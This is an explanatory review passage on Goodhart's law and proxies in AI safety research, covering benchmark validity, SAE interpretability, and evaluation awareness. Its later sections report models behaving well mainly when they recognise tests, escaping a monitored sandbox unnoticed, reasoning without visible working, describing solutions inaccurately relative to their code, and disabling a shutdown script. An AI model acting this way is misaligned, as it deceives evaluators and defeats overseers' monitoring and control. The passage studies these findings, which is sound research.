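Reading comprehension questions suit this approach because a short quotation can often settle the answer, even when the story is long. Obfuscated arguments are harder to handle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate for them, but it works only if, roughly, tiny errors in many steps can't add up to a different answer. It is still unknown whether real research questions meet that condition.

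### Signs of a sound division

Researchers can look for several signs before they commit years of work to a split:

- **Changing one part barely affects the others.** A team could train a model for debate, for example, and then repeat its honesty tests. If the results change a lot, the two subproblems need joint work.
- **The split works on a smaller problem that people can check as a whole.** One team could plant a fault in a model and have other teams solve their parts separately, then see whether the combined system finds the fault.
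- **Someone is responsible for the link.** If every team is working on a subproblem and nobody is testing whether the solutions would be enough together, the weakest part of the argument may get no attention.
- **The conclusions survive a different boundary.** A method that makes a model safe in isolation should still work when the model has tools, other AI systems and hurried users around it.
- **At least one subproblem is as hard as the original seems to be.** If every part turns out to be easy and nobody can explain where the difficulty went, the split has probably left it out.

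## How does work on a subproblem turn into work on a proxy?

Researchers rarely decide to replace their problem with a proxy. The team that tests its deception detectors on a thousand questions, for example, tries several detectors, keeps the most accurate, then tries variations on it and keeps the best of those. Other teams start from the published detector and try to beat its score. Each step is sensible, but after a year "a better detector" has come to mean one that scores higher on those thousand questions, and nobody has checked whether it catches more deception in ordinary use.

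In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them to control something. **Goodhart's law** is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, because some measures still work well as targets. How much a measure degrades depends largely on its errors.

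### Why the highest scorer disappoints

Suppose every method has a true value, meaning how much it would help with the original goal, and a test gives it a score:

score = value + error

Value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so an average method has a value of 0.

Since value and error have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, they contribute equally to it on average. This gives

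expected value = score ÷ 2

Now suppose researchers test 150 methods and pick the one with the highest score. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 150 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.7. Its true value is on average only half that, about 1.9. A team that reports 3.7 is overstating the method's value, even though the test is unbiased and nobody has made a mistake.

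Picking the winner was still worthwhile, because 1.9 is far better than average. If the researchers could see true values directly, the best of the 150 would be worth about 2.65, so the imperfect test gets them roughly 70% of that value.

The result gets worse when the methods resemble one another. The share of a score that reflects value is the variance of value divided by the total variance. If the standard deviation of value falls from 1 to 0.5, as it might once everyone is refining the same approach, that share drops from a half to a fifth. The winner still scores about 3.0 but has a value of 0.6.

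Averaging several tests helps if their errors are independent. With the original 150 methods and four such tests, the winner is worth about 2.4, compared with 1.9 when there is only one test. If all four tests have the same error, averaging them doesn't help.

### When a few errors are very large

Very large errors are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one, and they can wipe out the benefit of selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of value and have a much heavier tail, the expected value of the accepted methods falls back to the average as researchers accept only higher and higher scores. This happens because an enormous score is then far more likely to come from an enormous error than from enormous value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper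 limit, stricter selection keeps increasing the expected value.

Optimizing a proxy can be worse than useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the proxy's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

A simple example gives a feel for this. Suppose one method in a hundred has a bug that adds 10 to its score. Among 150 methods, there is a 78% chance that at least one has the bug, and then a buggy method almost certainly wins. The winner's expected value drops from 1.9 to about 0.6. A team that tested only 20 methods would do better, at about 1.1, because it would probably not meet the bug. (A score of 10 would make most teams suspicious, but smaller bugs are harder to spot.)

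Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in chatbots. Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and add a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. The proofs show that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. To check for heavy tails, the researchers used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. However, one was ambiguous, and the researchers could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

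Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of value, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't in practice. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of value, but only methods of middling value (between −1 and 1) have any errors, with a variance of 4. Very high scores therefore come almost entirely from middling methods, and the expected value levels off as selection gets stricter. (They put the limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1.) This kind of dependence might explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found earlier that too much training against a reward model made answers worse.

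### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

- **Regressional.** Selecting for the proxy also selects for error, as with the best of 150 methods. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because researchers can discount the scores in advance. But halving every score leaves the same method in first place, so the discount prevents an exaggerated claim without improving the choice.
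- **Extremal.** Selection leads to unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a reward model that learned from ordinary answers may misjudge the strange ones a chatbot produces after long training against it.
- **Causal.** People change the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long, but rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no more informative.
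- **Adversarial.** Someone with different aims exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

Gao and colleagues (2022) didn't expect the adversarial form in their experiments because their models were too weak for it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative write-up of a few days' tests on an Anthropic model, gives a recent example. An automatic grader had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, and peralice at first assumed the grader was wrong. In fact, the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, enough to make a real difference to what the solutions did.

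### Three faults in a proxy

When a team's proxy improves but its goal doesn't, there are at least three possible faults. In the case of the deception detector, they would look like this:

1. **The proxy never measured the goal.** Spotting false answers to factual questions may have little to do with spotting a true but misleading sales pitch.
2. **It stopped measuring the goal under optimization.** The first detectors worked for the right reasons, but after hundreds of variations the winner relies on quirks of the thousand questions.
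3. **It stopped measuring the goal as models changed.** The questions and the detector are the same as before, but a newer model recognizes the questions as a test and behaves differently.

Goodhart's law is mainly about the second fault. The first can exist before anyone optimizes anything. Reconstruction error, a common measure in interpretability research, may be an example. The remedies also differ. New questions of the same kind should expose a detector that relies on quirks of the old ones, but they won't help if that kind of question was never relevant, or if newer models recognize the new questions too.

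The second fault doesn't require bad faith. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that when many researchers try to raise scores on a popular test, the techniques that survive are those that suit the test. Language models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, than on the originals. They had probably seen some of the originals in training, which has the same effect as over-optimizing for the test. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users, may be another case.

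### Safety benchmarks that tracked general ability

The best-known evidence for the first fault is from 2024. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether **benchmarks** (standard tests for comparing models) that claim to measure safety mostly measure how capable a model is. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning.
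2. They combined these into one capabilities score per model, giving more weight to the tests on which models differed together. This single number captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

They reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 1 therefore means that the more capable model always looked safer, and −1 means it always looked less safe.

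| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight of long or difficult material | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
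| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they called **safetywashing**. They also blamed research incentives, since people who want a safety grant have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work. This resembles breeding cobras to collect a bounty, though the researchers may sincerely believe the description.

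The clearest example is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A second model is right 95% of the time but reports only 85% confidence. Its calibration is worse, but its Brier score is 0.0575, because the score also improves with accuracy. Across language models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for Brier scores but only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

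The finding doesn't show that all the highly correlated benchmarks were bad. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, one reader objected that more capable models also tend to be newer, and developers may have done more safety work on them. The correlation would then reflect the history of AI development more than it reflects the benchmark. One of the study's researchers agreed that the correlation depends on which models are in the sample and might not last, but defended it as a first guide to which safety problems will remain as models improve.

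The study's own advice supports the objection. According to its summary, training would ideally make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capabilities. If developers achieved this, even a perfect test of safety would correlate highly with capabilities. A high correlation is therefore a reason to doubt claims based on comparing different models, but it isn't enough by itself to show that a benchmark fails to measure safety.

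Comparing the same model with and without a safety method avoids much of the problem. Debate experiments similarly compare a judge's accuracy with and without a debate, so they can use reading questions such as QuALITY's even though more capable models answer those better. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to ignore rules about how to use a benchmark. They cite developers who reported results on one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's designers had included that part only for comparison.

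### How well do researchers check their benchmarks?

A test has **construct validity** if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their criteria to AI. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another and agree less with tests of other abilities. The safety benchmarks that tracked general ability did badly on the second criterion.

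Bean and colleagues checked how often researchers provide evidence that their benchmarks are valid. They searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks for language models. Only 53% of these papers gave any such evidence, even though an argument that the design captured what users want could be enough to count. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", a common target of alignment benchmarks.

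Just 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. In the rest, readers have little way to tell how much of the best-scoring model's lead is due to error.

Using convenient materials can also distort a test. Maths exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on their questions doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the target precisely, sampling questions to represent it, keeping some questions secret, and studying the errors. If models mostly fail for unrelated reasons, such as putting the answer in the wrong format, the benchmark is measuring something other than its target.

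The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may be better or worse than the ones it covered. Usually only one expert coded each paper, and when two experts coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a few disputed codings are unlikely to explain the low rate of statistical testing.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognized

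A valid test can stop working when a new model arrives. **Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and has been passing the company's trade secrets to students. Before an upcoming compliance check, it has a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record.

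The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but more than 80% of the time it said that it seemed to be in a test. According to Fortune (2025), outside testers at Apollo Research couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment to find out. The researchers looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent being tested. Some were sparse autoencoder features, including one for fake or suspicious content. The researchers found others by comparing the model's activity on opposite statements, such as that it was being tested or that it was having a real conversation. They then suppressed one pattern at a time and reran the scenarios.

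Suppressing any of the patterns made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also increased misbehaviour, to at most 8–9%. In the trade-secrets scenario, the model went from refusing to deleting the files. Its original answer hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that a model can be influenced by awareness it doesn't express. As a check, the researchers suppressed ten random features with the same strength. Mentions of testing fell less, and the model never misbehaved, so disruption alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

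The 8–9% figure needs the same caution as the score of the best of 150 methods, because it is the highest result from several patterns. Most of the others gave 1–5% or no misbehaviour at all. The results also varied between tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing | Misbehaviour, normal | Misbehaviour, awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
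| Sabotaging research (50) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the sabotage test, Sonnet 4.5 did far better than Sonnet 4 even when its awareness of being tested was suppressed, so much of the improvement appears genuine. On the tempting scenarios, awareness may account for most of the improvement. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognizing tests. That could happen without scheming, since recognizing a test might remind the model of its principles. The patterns might also have mixed awareness with something else, such as ethical reasoning, though Anthropic thought this less likely.

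In a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card that Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic declines to report full results for some of its older tests, which used scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5 had often recognized the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic no longer trusted them to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

### Evaluation awareness in 2026

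*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far, the company has seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

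Those effects don't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made them worse. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

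This may help explain a result from peralice, who added one line telling the model that its task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line reveals something about the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the newer model may have been better at working out what the testers wanted. But the result comes from a single task, which was an obvious trap.

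Changes in models can also undermine the monitors that developers use to catch bad behaviour outside tests. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than expected.

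*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives further figures. AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

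Monitors that read a model's written reasoning use it as a proxy for what the model is thinking, and the proxy gets worse as models can do more without writing anything down. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Counting how often a model mentions being tested has the same weakness. If a future model mentions it less, the tests may have become more realistic, or the model may only have stopped writing down its suspicions.

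## What did interpretability researchers learn when their measure improved but usefulness did not?

From 2023, many interpretability researchers worked on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a network's activity into simpler features. They judged an autoencoder mainly by how accurately it could rebuild the original activity from those features. New designs kept improving on this measure, but on practical tasks, simpler methods usually did as well as autoencoders or better.

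### Splitting a mixture into features

Early interpretability researchers studied single neurons and found many that seemed to do unrelated jobs. One neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was **superposition**, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. The activity at any moment is then a mixture of a few features:

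activity = (amount of feature 1 × its direction) + (amount of feature 2 × its direction) + …

If this is right, single neurons are the wrong thing to study, and researchers have to separate the mixture first.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a small network that tries to do this. Its first half turns the activity *x* into a long list of amounts *z*, one for each of its candidate features, which researchers call **latents**. Its second half multiplies each amount by that latent's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *x̂*. In the standard version, training tries to minimize

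loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activity and its reconstruction. The second term is λ, a number the researchers choose, times the sum of the amounts. This term discourages the use of many latents at once.

Suppose the activity is only two numbers, λ is 1, and the SAE has three latents: "cats" in the direction (1, 0), "cars" in the direction (0, 1) and "questions" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) could be 3 units of "cats" plus 4 of "cars", or 5 units of "questions". Both rebuild it exactly, but the first has a loss of 7 and the second a loss of 5, so training favours the second.

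Now suppose the activity is (3.2, 3.9). Using 5.04 units of "questions" alone leaves an error of about 0.05, for a loss of 5.09. Adding a little of "cats" can remove the error but raises the loss to 5.15. Training therefore favours leaving out the small remainder, whether it is noise or a faint sign of a cat.

### Why a lower error looked like progress

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers couldn't check directly whether an SAE had found them. Instead, they compared SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity (the same number of active latents). They assumed that an SAE with only a few active latents could reconstruct the model's activity well only if it had found the true features.

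In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), members of the company's interpretability team recall spending much of 2024 on SAEs. They found designs with lower reconstruction error but didn't know what to conclude from this. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great result but seemed unrealistic, and nobody could say how low the error had to be or what an SAE with a given error could be used for.

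Another common measure is how easily people or AI systems can describe what each latent responds to. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, describe a hypothetical SAE that would score very well on this measure while explaining almost nothing. Most of its latents would each detect one particular pair of words, and a few incomprehensible latents would do nearly all the reconstruction. The SAE would score well because its average latent would be easy to describe, so the researchers recommend giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

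### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a task that might matter even to people who don't care about interpretability, which was detecting when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. They compared SAEs with a **linear probe**, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from labelled examples. The SAE classifiers worked in a similar way but used only one or a few latents.

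The researchers expected the SAE classifiers to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses every number in the activity can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas a few meaningful latents might capture only what makes a request harmful.

The researchers trained classifiers on the activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they quoted a dangerous request but asked only how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training data.

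The researchers scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999. A single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

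Another comparison suggests a reason. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity, its AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had left out information, like the faint sign of a cat in the example, that hardly mattered until the prompts changed.

The test put SAEs at a disadvantage in two ways. The linear probe was nearly perfect, so an SAE could at best have tied with it. The researchers had also used SAEs to clean the data. They found a latent that separated the two classes well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. If they hadn't found this, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks too. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should beat the probe, since "harmful intent" may not be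 a simple combination of a few features.

### More than a hundred other datasets

A single task might just be a bad fit for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. To find conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage, they also tested classifiers with very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

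Comparing many SAEs with a few other methods could make SAEs look better by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on a separate test set. They asked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options would improve the test results. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAEs didn't meaningfully help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. Validation scores can be misleading when labels are wrong or the test data has changed, so in those cases the researchers compared SAEs directly with a standard linear probe, which did better on average.

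One latent seemed to detect the phrase "living room", with an AUC of 0.99 on English text. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it responded to the English words and not to the idea.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting dangerous biology questions. Their SAE classifier could use information from the whole prompt, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE classifiers that could do the same on 60 of their datasets. The share of datasets on which SAEs beat the ordinary methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when they also gave the ordinary methods a good way of using the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison.

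They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as classifiers, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that classification success is only a proxy for how useful SAEs are. It is stronger evidence of usefulness than low reconstruction error, because someone might want the classifier, but an SAE that classifies prompts poorly could still be good for something else.

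### Features that researchers already knew

Neither study could show whether the SAEs had found the model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating the features themselves. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and mixed about 20 at a time to make artificial activity. They then trained four types of SAE on it, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so the SAEs' settings matched the data.

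In the more realistic version, some features appeared far more often than others. All four types reconstructed the activity about equally well, explaining about 71% of its variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mostly found the most common features, which matter most for reducing reconstruction error.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods still explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the features (BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of 3,200). These results show that the reconstruction score was never a good proxy for whether an SAE has worked, but they don't show that SAEs can't work.

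Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions whose latents had to stay close to random starting directions. On automatic tests of how easy the latents are to describe, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and the restricted ones 0.87. On a test of changing one fact about a city in a model's output without changing others, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the restricted ones 0.73.

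This comparison is less damning than it sounds, because latents kept "close to random" can still learn. The restricted latents had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A latent can meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to its starting direction. Versions with fixed random directions did worse on some tests, scoring 0.57–0.62 for changing facts, but they matched a trained SAE at recognizing a concept from a single latent. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will often match a concept by chance.

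### Where autoencoders still help

SAEs seem most useful when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept. An SAE can reveal a pattern nobody had asked about, as it did with the question marks.

In another project, researchers using SAEs to study why models make things up found latents that were active only when a model recognized a person or thing, or only when it didn't. When they changed these latents' activity, the model invented facts about things it didn't know, or said "I don't know" to easy questions. This is much better evidence than a plausible description of the latents, because the researchers predicted a change in behaviour and then caused it.

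Even here, simpler methods can sometimes do the same job. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space. They then found they could have discovered this by checking which words and punctuation marks an ordinary probe responded to most strongly. SAEs still have some practical advantages, since public collections already include descriptions of many latents, and one SAE can reveal several separate patterns at once.

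Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded that SAEs were worth keeping as a tool but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into them, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. They said their own result wouldn't have been enough to change direction, but several other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for tasks such as steering a model's behaviour or removing dangerous knowledge, and this persuaded them.

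### Google DeepMind's new procedure

In December 2025, the team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It now judges interpretability work by whether it helps with a specific safety problem, and recommends that other researchers do roughly the following:

1. **Choose a real goal.** The team calls this a "North Star". An example is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognize a test.
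2. **Find a proxy task that would change your mind.** The task has to be possible with current models, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it. Researchers should ask whether success would make them believe they were closer to the real goal. If it wouldn't, they need another task.
3. **Try the simplest methods first.** These include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning and training a linear probe. Researchers should develop a new method only when these fail.
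4. **Limit open exploration.** Researchers can follow their curiosity without a proxy task, but should set a time limit in advance. The team aims for about two weeks. At the end, they should look for a task that tests what they think they have learned, and extend the time only once if they can't find one.

Reconstruction error fails the second step because the team couldn't say how halving the error would have changed its beliefs. The third step might have saved effort too. When Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the best way to suppress it came from comparing the model's activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

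The team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the procedure can work. The model was solving a series of maths problems and had learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down, which looked like an attempt to survive. The researchers began by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internal activity. (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.)

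### Could the new tasks fail in the same way?

A proxy task can become a target just as reconstruction error did, and Google DeepMind's team itself warns about Goodhart's law. A lie detector might pass a test by spotting models that write "I should lie now", but miss any model that lies without saying so. The team tells researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal, though this helps only if they can think of the right ones.

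*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that the new approach will also change which research survives. Interpretability methods take more resources than ordinary ones but have to beat them on the same tasks, so the research that survives will be whatever performs best, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model. Understanding and task performance are both supposed to count, but the critique expects performance to crowd out understanding because only performance has a score. The team responds that a task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers can predict what a change to the model will do, or try to discover a goal that someone else has hidden in it.

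Others worry more that the procedure would prevent breakthroughs. In a comment on the announcement, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important ones. Before they had their theories, Newton and Darwin couldn't have explained how those theories would change the world, and they might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. One commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that made safety research necessary.

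The team's own examples give Ngo some support. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. A proxy task of increasing misbehaviour could have misled them, because they might have chosen a change that caused misbehaviour directly and learned nothing about the tests. In another project Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they found anything they could test, so a strict two-week limit might have ended the project.

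Google DeepMind accepts that some of the field should do this kind of research. It argues that too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it, and that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. Both claims are plausible, but neither is easy to test. Although researchers can count the months they wasted on SAEs, they can't tell how many discoveries they would have missed by stopping every unpromising project after two weeks.

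### The case for full reverse-engineering

Four days after the announcement, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by OpenAI researcher Leo Gao (2025), defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao compares the practical approach to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each value gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a debugger that shows everything can reveal mistakes the programmer hadn't thought to look for. Researchers who know why a safety method works are also more likely to predict when it will stop working.

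Gao agrees that research needs feedback but thinks full reverse-engineering can provide its own. For example, researchers can replace part of a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and check whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and gradually make them stricter. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. By late 2025, Gao's team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

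That is a large improvement, but Gao's team trained new, small models designed to be simple, and Gao only guesses that the methods would extend to existing ones. One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much detail about the world for a person to hold in mind. The commenter saw little difference between aiming for a better partial understanding and the practical approach. The remaining disagreement is about what counts as progress in the meantime. Google DeepMind wants researchers to validate even ambitious work on outside tasks, while Gao is willing to wait if the explanations keep getting more rigorous.

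*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which researchers train an AI assistant to predict a model's behavior from its internal activity. The assistant must pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can read. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they are the model's true features.

### Developments in 2026

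Reconstruction error has proved more useful for training an interpretability tool than for judging it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activity in words, and a second to rebuild the activity from the description. Training rewarded only accurate reconstruction, but the researchers judged the descriptions by whether they helped people and AI agents find problems. The descriptions helped Anthropic discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those using other methods. The describing model can still invent things, an objection raised in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, so the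 team checked its main findings with other methods.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) offers a new defence of SAEs. Peng and colleagues predicted that larger SAEs would keep the common features that smaller ones find and add rarer ones. This held for SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and they conclude that larger SAEs are promising. Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs pick up common features first, but their SAEs missed most of the rare ones despite having a latent for each. Finding the same features repeatedly is good evidence that they aren't accidents of training, but it doesn't show that they are useful.

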